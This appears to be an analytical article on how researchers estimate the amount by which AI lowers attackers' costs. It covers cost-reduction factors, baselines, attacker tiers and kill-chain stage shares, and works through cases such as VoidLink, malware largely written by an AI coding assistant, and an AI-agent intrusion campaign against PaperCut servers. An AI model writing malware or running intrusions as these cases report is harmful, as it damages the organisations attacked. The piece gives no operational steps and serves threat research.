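# How researchers estimate the amount by which AI cuts attackers' costs

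## What is being measured when AI is said to cut an attacker's costs?

Attacker cost is the working time, skilled people, money and elapsed time that an attack requires. In computer security, this cost has long limited the most sophisticated intrusions to states and well-organised criminals. AI models can now write code and look for flaws in software. When connected to tools, they can also act as agents, taking many steps towards a goal by themselves. These abilities can replace work that an attacker would otherwise do or pay for. The amount of work replaced matters to AI developers in particular, because several of them have promised, in published safety frameworks, to strengthen their safeguards once a model makes serious attacks much easier.

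The evidence often comes from accounts of individual attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025 that the AI company Anthropic disclosed. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Neither figure measures a cost reduction. The first is a rate of output, and calculating the saving would also require an estimate of how many victims the same person could have reached in a month without AI. The second is the share of the work done by AI, and the group may have saved little if the steps left to people were the slow ones.

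### Labour, team size and elapsed time

Labour is usually measured in person-days, where one person-day is one day of work by one person. Ten people who work five days a week for six weeks put in 300 person-days, and so does one person who works for sixty weeks. A method that counts only labour gives both attacks the same cost, but they are different threats. Someone has to recruit the ten people, pay them and trust them to keep quiet, which most lone criminals cannot do. However, the group finishes in six weeks, perhaps before the target's owner installs the update that fixes the flaw they rely on. The person working alone needs nobody's cooperation, but must have every skill the attack requires and keep working for more than a year while the target's software and staff change.

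An attacker also can't shorten a job proportionally by adding people. New members need instruction, everyone loses time to coordination, and some steps have to wait for others, so sixty people would probably not finish the same job in one week.

If everyone works full time, labour equals team size multiplied by elapsed time, so multiplying the reductions in team size and elapsed time gives the reduction in labour. Suppose one person with AI does in one week what took ten people 13 weeks. Team size has fallen by a factor of 10, elapsed time by a factor of 13 and labour by a factor of 130. A headline writer could accurately use any of these figures.

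The same saving in labour can also have quite different effects. If AI cuts the 300-person-day job to 30 person-days, one person might do it in six weeks, in which case somebody who could never have assembled a team can now attempt the attack. Or the same ten people might finish in three days, which doesn't enable anyone new to attempt the attack but leaves defenders much less time to react. Elapsed time also includes hours when no person is working, because an agent is running overnight or everyone is waiting for a victim to open an email, so an agent can save a lot of labour without bringing the end date any closer.

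The skill an attack requires is separate from the labour it takes. A model that triples an expert's speed but still leaves beginners unable to finish an attack saves labour without adding new attackers. If a model lets a beginner finish in twenty days an attack that takes an expert five, more people can carry out the attack, although it takes them more labour than it takes the expert.

An attacker's costs also depend on the chance of success. If an attempt costs $10,000 and one in ten succeeds, the expected cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successful attempts) is $100,000. If the success rate rises to one in five, that figure falls to $50,000, even though each attempt still costs $10,000. The figure doesn't account for the possibility that a failed attempt might alert the target.

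The total price of an attack can leave out the main obstacle to carrying it out. *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) describes a tool in which users list the resources that each stage of an attack requires, with a range of prices. The tool then suggests which types of criminal could mount the attack. Matching the total price to an attacker's presumed wealth turned out not to be very useful, since the wealthiest attacker is not always the most likely one. The tool instead rules out any type of attacker who lacks the required money, time, technical skill, willingness to break the law, or access. In one example, the target is a ship's navigation display with no internet connection. A unit to practise on costs $10,000 to $30,000, but the main obstacle is getting onto the bridge or bribing someone who is already there.

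### The cost-reduction factor and the cost of a whole attack

Write C0 for the cost without the AI under assessment and C1 for the cost with it. The cost-reduction factor is

R = C0 / C1

and the share saved is 1 − C1/C0, which equals 1 − 1/R. A factor of 2 saves 50%, a factor of 10 saves 90% and a factor of 100 saves 99%. The step from 90% to 99% looks minor as a percentage, yet the same budget now pays for ten times as many attacks. A factor below 1 means that the AI made the work more expensive, which does happen when people spend longer checking its output than they would have spent on the task. R has no meaning until one knows what C counts: there is an R for labour, one for money and one for elapsed time, and the three-month example above shows how far apart they can lie.

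To estimate C for an entire attack, researchers usually divide it into stages. The standard division is the attack chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin popularised as the Cyber Kill Chain. It has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, choosing and studying a target
2. weaponization, preparing the malicious file or program
3. delivery, getting it to the target
4. exploitation, setting it off
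5. installation, securing a lasting presence
6. command and control, opening a channel for remote instructions
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing data or making a system unavailable

The total is then a sum over the stages:

C = Σ (person-days in the stage × day rate + expenses in the stage)

The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, so a large saving on one stage can be a modest saving overall. If a stage makes up half of the cost and AI cuts that stage's cost to a tenth, the attack still costs 55% of what it did, and R, the cost without AI divided by the cost with it, is about 1.8. Analysts therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that take a large share of the total.

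The day rate assumed for labour can change R considerably. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind converted experts' estimates of labour into dollars using a salary of $500,000, or roughly $2,000 for each of 250 working days. Suppose the 300-person-day job also has $50,000 of expenses that AI does not affect, and AI cuts the labour to 30 days. At $2,000 a day, the cost falls from $650,000 to $110,000, and R is 5.9. For an attacker in a country where the same skills cost $500 a day, the same tenfold cut in labour reduces the cost from $200,000 to $65,000, and R is 3.1.

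C1 should also include the cost of the AI itself, and published figures differ in which expenses they include. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost comparison of AI agents on attacking and defending tasks, adds up the charges for running the model and, on its defensive tasks, for paid lookup services. It leaves out servers, storage and the time of the human analysts who review the results. Leaving these out is reasonable when comparing agents, but it makes the total a lower bound on what an attack costs a real group.

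C0 has a similar ambiguity, at least for states. RAND, an American policy research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a way of running code through the Chrome browser might cost, say, $500,000 to buy or develop. A state agency that already maintains such tools and reuses them many times pays much less for one more attack. AI that makes the tools cheaper to develop would save a newcomer most of the $500,000 but save the agency little on its next operation.

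The kill chain's seven stages are coarse, so researchers who need more detail use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour drawn from real incidents. It separates tactics, which are aims such as gaining initial access, from techniques, which are ways to achieve them, such as sending a deceptive email with an attachment. Haga, Meland and Sindre concede that the kill chain suits malware from outside a network better than it suits other attacks, such as those that deceive people or flood a service with traffic.

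Rodriguez and colleagues want to use such stages as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. They would fix a set of typical attacks and record how the cost of each stage changes as models improve. The comparison is apt partly because this method would share a problem with every price index. The result depends on what is in the basket, and attackers change which attacks they choose when costs change.

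### Cheaper than what?

Every reduction is relative to a baseline, the cost or success rate without the AI under assessment. There are at least four candidates. Imagine a new model that brings some job down to 8 person-days:

| Baseline | Person-days under the baseline | R for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | 40 | 5 |
| Search engine only, including any AI summaries it returns | 32 | 4 |
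| Best freely downloadable model | 16 | 2 |
| Last year's best commercial model | 10 | 1.25 |

The numbers are invented, but the spread is the point. One model and one job can support "five times cheaper" and "hardly any change".

The right baseline depends on the question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) concerns how much AI as a whole adds to the harm from cyberattacks, so its baseline is an attacker who makes negligible use of AI or none. Such attackers are becoming rare, so the numbers for this baseline have to come from older cases and expert judgement. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know only what that model adds to what attackers can already get, which is usually called marginal risk. The baseline is then the models attackers can already download, which nobody can withdraw, and it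 changes with every new release.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total reduction in costs, because the reductions multiply across releases. Ten successive models that each cut costs by a factor of 1.25 cut them by a factor of about 9 in total, but a developer who looked at one release at a time could find nothing alarming at any step.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) makes a related complaint about the attacker evaluators assume. If one laboratory assumes a beginner and another a trained professional, each measures "a delta against a different zero", and their results cannot be compared even if both call it "uplift".

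### Who the attacker is

The most common way of fixing the attacker is a scale of five tiers, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), which RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*:

| Tier | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
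| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades |

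Insiders are an exception in the OC3 row because they have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access to the organisation.

RAND merged funding, skill, headcount, access and infrastructure into one scale to allow rough comparisons, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The resources listed for a given level are not equivalent to one another. At Google DeepMind's salary figure, employing OC4's 100 people for a year would cost $50 million, five times the OC4 budget. Real groups also match different levels on different attributes. Zhang, who keeps six attributes separate, describes a criminal group of five whose budget of $50,000 to $1 million would place it in OC3, but whose time horizon of at most a week would place it in OC1.

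Uplift is the improvement AI makes in what a given attacker achieves, or in how fast they achieve it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes worrying uplift as a meaningful reduction in the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. These are three different quantities, and the Forum notes that firms have not settled how much uplift counts as significant.

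Rodriguez and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous even if the attackers are the same people. At R = 10, the 300-person-day job takes six weeks of one person's labour, which fits the time and headcount of OC2. If AI also supplies the missing skill, a single professional can carry out an attack that used to need a syndicate, which is capability uplift. If the work still requires ten specialists, the uplift is in throughput, and the syndicate can run up to ten such attacks with the labour that one used to take. It may run fewer if something other than intrusion limits it. For example, a gang that can negotiate only three ransoms at a time gains little from a fourth victim.

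Murray and colleagues take the division further by modelling expected annual harm as the product of four numbers: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage done by each success. R is not one of the four, so estimating harm from a cost reduction requires an assumption about what attackers do with the savings. That assumption is usually supported by weaker evidence than R is.

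### Where the figures come from

Nearly all the published numbers come from five kinds of evidence. Incident reports reconstruct what attackers did in a real case, and sometimes how long they took. In expert estimates, specialists judge what an attack would require with or without AI. In timed trials, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. In capture-the-flag tests, a model must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system, and researchers can compare its results with human competitors' times. Studies of running costs record what an AI agent's attempts cost and how many succeed.

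Almost all of these figures concern cyberattacks, mostly for practical reasons. A researcher can build a vulnerable network on an ordinary server, let a model or a person attack it legally, and know within hours whether the attack worked. Competitions have left records of how long skilled people need, and security professionals charge known rates. Biological weapons can't be studied this way, because the work takes laboratories, materials and manual skill, and nobody is allowed to run the whole task as a test. Researchers measure proxies instead. In one trial that Zhang describes, beginners with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as beginners who had only internet search. That difference in accuracy can't be converted into person-days or dollars.

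## What can a single incident show about time and team size?

One advantage of incident reports over trials and tests is that the attackers are real. VoidLink comes closer than most cases to matching the claim that one person with AI did in a week what used to take a team months. It is a malware framework for Linux servers. It combines an implant, a program that keeps an attacker's access to a machine, with software for controlling many implants at once. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, found early copies in December 2025. In *Unveiling VoidLink* (13 January 2026), its analysts counted 37 add-on modules and credited "developers", in the plural, with command of several programming languages. The analysts at first thought that a coordinated team had worked on it for months.

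A week later Check Point published a different explanation. The developer had left a server directory open to the internet, and its files included source code, test reports and a detailed plan that scheduled 30 weeks of work for three teams. Check Point had also watched the software grow much faster than planned. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written nearly all of the code, probably under one person's direction, and that a working implant existed in under a week. By then the project had more than 88,000 lines of code.

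Dividing 30 weeks by one week gives a reduction factor of 30 for elapsed time, and the factor for labour would be higher. Both factors depend on the 30 weeks, which nobody measured.

### The 30-week plan as a baseline

The plan was written by the AI assistant in TRAE, a programming environment from the Chinese company ByteDance. The developer asked it for a development plan before asking for any code, and it produced schedules, task lists and coding rules for three teams that, according to Check Point, never existed. The earliest of these documents, dated 27 November 2025, covers 20 weeks, and the planning material as a whole covers more than 30 weeks. Check Point gives no headcount for the teams, so the plan doesn't imply a definite amount of labour.

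Two months later, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) treated the plan's schedule as the time human programmers would have needed, describing VoidLink as what "normally would have been a 30-week engineering effort". It also dropped the word "likely", which the analysts had used in January when they attributed VoidLink to a lone developer.

There is some evidence that AI models are bad at estimating durations. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would take on 68 tasks and then timed them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.6 times for its GPT-4o. This is only indirectly relevant, because those models were predicting their own speed. The VoidLink schedule was for people, and models are trained on a great deal of text about how long people take. The result is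 a reason to distrust the 30-week figure, but it doesn't show what the right number would be.

The comparison also sets the plan for the complete framework against a week's work that produced only a first working version. On 13 January, almost seven weeks after the date of the earliest plan, Check Point still described most components as close to completion. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, gives a development time of around two months, which lowers the factor for elapsed time to about 3.4. Its analysts add that a small team would have struggled to match this without AI. Their opinion, which they don't quantify, is the closest thing to a human baseline in any of these accounts.

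It is also unclear when the work began. The developer gave the AI a small existing codebase and a file of design ideas, and the AI then rewrote the code from end to end. Talos found victims of VoidLink dating back to September 2025, two months before the supposed start. It judges that those victims had version 1.0 and that the leaked plans were for version 2.0, which would explain the discrepancy. A separate leak contained at least four generations of one component. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* calls this component "clearly not a pure LLM creation" because a person had repeatedly tested it on real systems. If the design of version 2.0 drew on lessons from version 1.0, part of the work behind it was done before the supposed start.

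The developer's skill also matters. Check Point credits this person with deep security knowledge and a disciplined way of directing the AI, so VoidLink is not evidence that a beginner could have built it the same way. To calculate the saving, C0 should be what the same person, starting from the same code, would have spent without AI. Such an expert might have needed far less than 30 weeks to write a leaner program that did the same job, or might never have attempted it alone.

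### Counting lines instead

One could ignore the plan and estimate the baseline from the size of the software. Software engineers have a standard formula for this, called COCOMO, which they fitted to records of past projects. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, applied it to 456 pieces of malware from 1975 to 2016, using the coefficients for small, experienced teams:

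effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

duration in months = 2.5 × (effort)^0.38

For 88,000 lines of code, the formulas give 264 person-months of work over 21 months, or about 13 people. That is about 1,150 times the labour of one person working for one week.

This is even less believable than 30. Calleja and colleagues did not know who had written most of their samples, so they could not check the modelled effort against anybody's working hours. They also found one copied block of more than 22,000 lines, about a quarter of VoidLink's length, which would take almost no effort to add to a project. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) notes that heavily obscured code also inflates the line count and therefore the estimate. AI makes the problem worse because a model can produce lines with almost no human effort,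 and 88,000 of its lines may do no more than 30,000 written carefully by a person.

Comparing project sizes does help with team size. A banking trojan called KINS had 89,460 lines in 2011, so criminals could produce malware as large as VoidLink long before AI could write it. Most malware is much smaller. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,032 malware projects, with an average of 5,721 lines and a modelled team of 1.11 people. According to the model, a lone author was already normal, but VoidLink is unusual because its lone author produced a project fifteen times the average size.

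The factor for VoidLink depends on which of these figures one chooses:

| Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Quantity | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-week plan | About two months | Elapsed time | 2.3 |
| 30-week plan | About two months | Elapsed time | 3.4 |
| 20-week plan | One week | Elapsed time | 20 |
| 30-week plan | One week | Elapsed time | 30 |
| 30-week plan, assuming four people per team | One person for one week | Labour | 360 |
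| 264 person-months, from the line count | One person for one week | Labour | About 1,150 |

Every entry in the left-hand column is a guess produced by some kind of model. The guesses vary too widely to average, and I would not describe any row as the saving from AI.

Even a sound factor would apply only to building the malware, and the saving on a whole operation would be smaller unless AI cut the cost of the other stages as much. In January, Check Point had seen no infections. Talos found victims, but the group that attacked them apparently used no AI tools to break in or to move around afterwards. Talos also can't rule out that some of this activity was an authorised security exercise.

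### What the VoidLink files do establish

The end date is well supported. A test report dated 4 December records working software and the 88,000 lines, and by then somebody had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files and whose timestamps the developer did not control. The evidence for the start date is weaker because it comes from the developer's own files. But the code follows the plan's rules on style and structure so closely that most of it probably came after the plan. If so, the project grew by about 12,500 lines a day. Nobody types that much, so either AI generated the code or the developer copied it.

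Check Point then tested whether AI could have generated VoidLink. Its analysts gave the leaked specifications to a model in the same programming environment and told it to build the framework one stage at a time. The resulting code resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This supports the claim that AI did the coding, but the test doesn't measure how long the project took, because the analysts skipped the design work by starting with finished specifications and didn't report their hours. They also had no comparison group of programmers working without AI.

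The case supports a fairly strong claim about C1, namely that a skilled developer with AI can turn a design and a small codebase into a large working framework in about a week. One example is enough to show that this is possible, though the number of people involved remains an inference.

### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign from the late summer of 2026 has much better timings. GreyNoise, a company whose sensors attract and record attackers' traffic, followed a probably Russian-speaking attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage their printers. GreyNoise published a log with times to the second, from which one can calculate how long each step took:

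| Time since the attacker created the workspace | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 hours 55 minutes | First break-in at a real organisation |
| 6 hours 15 minutes | Administrator control of that organisation's network |
| 17 hours 45 minutes | Launch of the full campaign, with 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 49 hours | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker had existing work to build on, although GreyNoise describes the workspace as empty. PaperCut had issued emergency patches four days earlier for flaws that, as SC Media reports, attackers were already exploiting. Somebody else had therefore found the flaws, which is often the expensive part. The attacker also had a library of public hacking tools, a list of countries to avoid that came from earlier campaigns, and a server that had been used against other products since July.

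The log records elapsed time but almost nothing about labour. At one point the software asked for permission to continue. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, an independent account based on files from the attacker's server, mentions notes about a user who interrupted a long scan. So somebody was watching for at least part of the time. If that was one person, the labour up to the first break-in was between a few minutes and four hours. Blackpoint's analysts believe AI mainly reduced the human effort of research, debugging and keeping track of targets. That seems right to me, but they don't report hours of labour either.

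The 26 seconds is the least informative number in the table, because an ordinary script can also attack many servers in parallel once someone has written and tested it. If AI saved anything, it was in the hours before the launch. To estimate that saving, one would need to know how long a skilled person takes to get from the same security advisory to the same result.

Cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. The attacker broke into 440 PaperCut servers but gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker did not follow up on many of the others. Cost per success would be about 37 times as high if only those 12 counted. Blackpoint also found a list that sorted 291 failed targets by cause, which is unusually useful because most reports leave out failures.

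### Collections of cases

Studying more cases may not solve the problem of relying on one. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

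The score combines the user's apparent intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or possible harm. An account scores more for using an agentic coding tool, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, grades the user's technical skill. The score does not measure cost, and the data contain no working hours, spending or comparison with attackers who lacked AI. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They still take the rise to suggest that AI makes sophisticated operations easier. That goes beyond the data, because a record of what people asked a model for doesn't show how hard they would have found the work without it.

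The study is more useful for showing where AI might reduce attackers' costs. Two thirds of the accounts used AI to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. If this pattern holds for attackers generally, AI is mostly cutting the cost of preparation, and its effect on the cost of a whole attack depends on preparation's share of the total. But the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, so it leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or ran their own.

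For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 malware samples with some link to AI and looked for them on its customers' computers. It found 12, or 3%. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, samples that companies used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

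This 3% should not be read as a success rate for criminals who use AI. The inclusion rule was so broad that a program for secretly mining cryptocurrency qualified if its filename contained "ChatGPT", and most of the demonstrations were never meant for real victims. The records from customers' computers also stop in June 2025, so VoidLink, had it been in the collection, would have counted as malware that never reached anyone. Unit 42 could include only malware whose link to AI was visible, and analysts learned of VoidLink's link from leaked files, not from the malware itself.

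Such evidence can easily become circular. Most of the study's 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program whose developer built seven versions in six days. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign that AI helped. Other researchers had also concluded that AI helped build FunkSec, but if researchers identify malware as AI-written because it appeared quickly, they can't then use it to show that AI makes development faster.

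Arctic Wolf, another security company, linked only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware in its own collection to known targeted attacks or known attackers. Both collections suggest that writing malware has become much more common than using it successfully. This is a useful check on conclusions drawn from VoidLink, although some of the unlinked malware may come from attackers nobody has identified yet.

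### Which incidents come to light

Investigators learned the details of VoidLink and the PaperCut campaign because the attackers left files exposed on their own servers, which careful attackers don't do. Check Point similarly notes that skilled users of AI leave few traces on criminal forums. It is hard to say which way this biases the figures. If the careful groups are also the most capable, the largest savings may be in cases that investigators never see. But if people who depend heavily on AI are more careless, the visible cases will overstate how much of the work AI usually does.

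The companies that publish these reports have their own interests. Check Point announced VoidLink as the start of an era, and striking cases attract customers. Unit 42 concluded more soberly that existing products caught everything, which suits a company that sells those products. AI developers benefit from appearing vigilant. These interests don't make the facts false, but they affect which cases get reported and which number goes into the headline. Outsiders can check a report only if it includes technical traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints. Independent researchers disputed one earlier disclosure by Anthropic because it had none.

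Failures are the largest gap in this evidence. A developer who gives up after a week with an AI agent produces no malware for anyone to find, and defenders seldom investigate an attack that their systems blocked. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* summarises an exception, a Unit 42 investigation in which both of an AI's autonomous attempts failed because the targets required a login. Unit 42 still presented this as a near miss.

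Incident reports don't include failure rates for AI-assisted or human projects, and those rates can change R a great deal. Suppose that ten developers each spend a week trying to build something like VoidLink with AI, and one succeeds. Each success then takes an average of ten weeks of work, so against a 30-week baseline R falls from 30 to 3. If half of human projects also fail, the baseline becomes 60 weeks per success and R becomes 6.

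### What a report needs to support a cost figure

The record of an attack on nine Mexican government agencies comes closer than most to showing the time and team size involved. Check Point Research (2026) reports that investigators recovered logs of 34 sessions between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, in which a single operator typed 1,088 prompts and the AI executed 5,317 commands. If each prompt took the operator two to five minutes, the work took between 36 and 91 hours, or roughly 5 to 11 working days. The minutes per prompt are a guess, but knowing the length of each session would let researchers measure the operator's time instead. That would give a decent estimate of the labour with AI, but not of the labour the same attack would have needed without it.

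To support a cost-reduction factor for an attack, an incident report needs all of the following:

1. The result that the attacker reached, and the stage of the attack at which the clock stops. A working program, a first break-in and a completed theft are different results.
2. Start and end times, at least one of them from a system that the attacker did not control.
3. What the attacker already had: code, tools, servers, stolen passwords, and flaws that other people had found.
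4. The number of people involved, their skills, and the hours they worked, with the evidence for each.
5. A log that separates the AI's work from the people's, including the time people spent checking and correcting it.
6. Spending on AI models, servers, and any tools or access the attacker bought.
7. Failed and abandoned attempts, at least those by the same attacker.
8. How the investigators found the case, and technical evidence that others can check.
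9. A baseline for the same result from the same starting point, with its source. A comparable attack from before AI would do, or estimates from specialists who have not seen how long the AI took. A schedule written by the AI would not.

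## What would the attack have cost without AI?

Researchers can't rerun a past attack without AI, so they estimate what it would have cost from other evidence. Some ask specialists how much work each stage would take. Others use records of similar work from before AI models could help, or the prices people charge for parts of an attack. For the same piece of work, these methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

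### Google DeepMind's survey of experts

Rodriguez and colleagues surveyed specialists about entire attacks. According to *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), they wanted to find the bottlenecks where AI could most disrupt the usual costs, so that defenders know what to protect first. The team had already listed likely bottlenecks using the case files of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and used the survey to check that list.

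The researchers chose thirteen attacks from 2010 or later that caused or could have caused catastrophic loss of life, serious economic damage or state-level espionage. The list includes the Stuxnet worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, and the data breaches at Equifax and Marriott.

Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated what it would take to repeat these attacks. To keep the answers comparable, they all imagined the same attacker, a security expert of median skill for Google who had no AI tools. Each expert assessed two attacks, working from a detailed account of what the attackers had done and achieved at every stage. For each stage, they gave a range for the person-days of work and another for direct expenses such as hardware, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.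 They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the survey would not simply reflect the original attackers' mistakes.

This produced twenty sets of estimates, two for each of seven attacks and one for each of the other six. When an attack had two sets, each expert read the other's numbers and reasoning and could revise their own. For the other six attacks, a second expert commented anonymously on the estimates.

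Rodriguez and colleagues converted the person-days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each stage's share of the total. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if its share was at least 10%. They write that they converted the "initial" estimates, so the published figures may not include the experts' revisions.

| Stage | n | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
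| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

The paper does not define n, but it is presumably the number of attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck. According to the text, the averages cover only those attacks. That can't be true of the whole table, because a stage that takes at least 10% of the cost in every attack counted can't average 3.2%. The shares also add up to 100.5%, as one would expect from rounded averages over all thirteen attacks.

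The SolarWinds operation of 2020 distorts the average figures for actions on objectives, the last stage of an attack. Spies hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and then broke into the networks of selected victims. Excluding SolarWinds lowers the stage's average from 17.60% to 11.00% of an attack's cost, and from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages do cover thirteen attacks, the experts must have put this stage of SolarWinds at about $6.6 million, or 97% of that operation's cost.

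### From stage shares to the whole attack

The shares make it possible to calculate what a saving on one stage does to the total. Let w_i be stage i's share of the cost without AI, and r_i the factor by which AI cuts the cost of that stage. The stage costs w_i × C0 without AI and w_i × C0 / r_i with it. Adding up the stages gives C1 = C0 × Σ(w_i / r_i), and since R = C0 / C1,

R = 1 / Σ(w_i / r_i)

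Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only some parts of it run faster.

Suppose AI cuts weaponization to a tenth of its cost and changes nothing else. Weaponization now costs 3.6% of the original total, the other stages still cost 64%, and R is about 1.5. The table gives some other cases, with the survey's shares scaled to add up to 100%:

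| What AI does | Cost that remains | R |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts weaponization to a tenth | 68% | 1.5 |
| Makes weaponization free | 64% | 1.6 |
| Cuts weaponization and reconnaissance to a tenth | 51% | 2.0 |
| Makes weaponization and reconnaissance free | 45% | 2.2 |
| Makes the three most expensive stages free | 28% | 3.6 |
| Cuts every stage to a tenth | 10% | 10 |

The stages that AI doesn't affect limit how high R can go. For AI to make attacks ten times cheaper, it must therefore produce large savings in nearly every stage, including those that look minor. The 10% threshold for calling a stage a bottleneck is also quite generous, since making a stage of that size free gives an R of only 1.1.

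When AI cuts the cost of one stage, every stage's share of the total changes. After a tenfold cut in the cost of weaponization, that stage is only 5% of the new total, and reconnaissance has gone from 19% to 28%. A further tenfold cut would save about 5% of that new total, so anyone who tracks successive models has to recalculate the shares each time.

An R calculated from average cost shares may not describe any individual attack. If reconnaissance and weaponization were free, SolarWinds would have cost at most 3% less, because almost all the money went on its final stage. Under the same assumption, the average shares for the other twelve attacks give an R of about 2.5. Averaging the shares also treats every attack as equally expensive. SolarWinds would account for more than half the cost of repeating all thirteen attacks, and making the same two stages free would cut the total cost by only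 30%, for an R of 1.4.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that attackers keep using the same methods at new prices, but in practice they can switch. Suppose an attacker can get into a company either with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, or by deceiving an employee. The exploit costs $100,000. Deception costs $120,000, of which $100,000 is research on the staff, so without AI the attacker chooses the exploit. If AI cuts the cost of the research to a tenth and doesn't help with exploits, the formula gives an R of 1 for the exploit. But the attacker switches to deception, which now costs $30,000, so the real R is 3.3.

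Basing the estimate on historical attacks can also make R too high. C0 should be the cost of the cheapest way to reach the same result without AI, and the route attackers took in 2015 may not be the cheapest. For example, someone who can buy a working password from another criminal can skip much of the chain. If the survey priced a longer route than necessary, attackers could have made some of the apparent saving without AI.

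Weaponization complicates the estimate because attackers can reuse what it produces. With the survey's shares, if an attacker uses one piece of malware against ten targets but repeats every other stage for each, weaponization is about 5% of the total cost. Cutting its cost to a tenth then gives an R of 1.05 instead of 1.5. In a campaign like the PaperCut one, where one round of preparation led to 440 break-ins, the preparation cost per victim would be small even without AI.

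The sum needs separate terms for expenses other than labour. If half of the weaponization cost goes on things that AI can't make cheaper, such as test equipment, a tenfold cut in labour costs reduces the stage's cost by a factor of only 1.8, and the R for the whole attack falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Rodriguez and colleagues collected data on expenses separately from labour, but the published averages don't separate the two.

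A simple sum of stage costs leaves out the cost of repeating earlier stages after a failure. Suppose that delivery fails half the time and the attacker has to start again after each failure. Each success then takes, on average, two rounds of reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery. If AI makes delivery reliable but no cheaper, the expected cost per success falls by a factor of about 1.6. The formula, however, would give an R of at most 1.1 even if AI made delivery free, because delivery is only 8% of the cost in the survey.

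### How far to trust the survey

Ten people from one employer are a small and rather unusual sample. They probably use similar tools and have learned from the same colleagues. They also attack systems legally, so they have little reason to know what a criminal spends on finding accomplices or hiding from the police.

Each attack has only one or two estimates, so it is hard to separate differences between attacks from differences between experts. For the seven attacks with two estimates, the gap between the initial figures would show how much two qualified people disagree about the same work. The paper does not report those gaps, or the experts' ranges and confidence ratings. If two experts often differed by a factor of three, an average such as 35.94% is far less exact than it looks.

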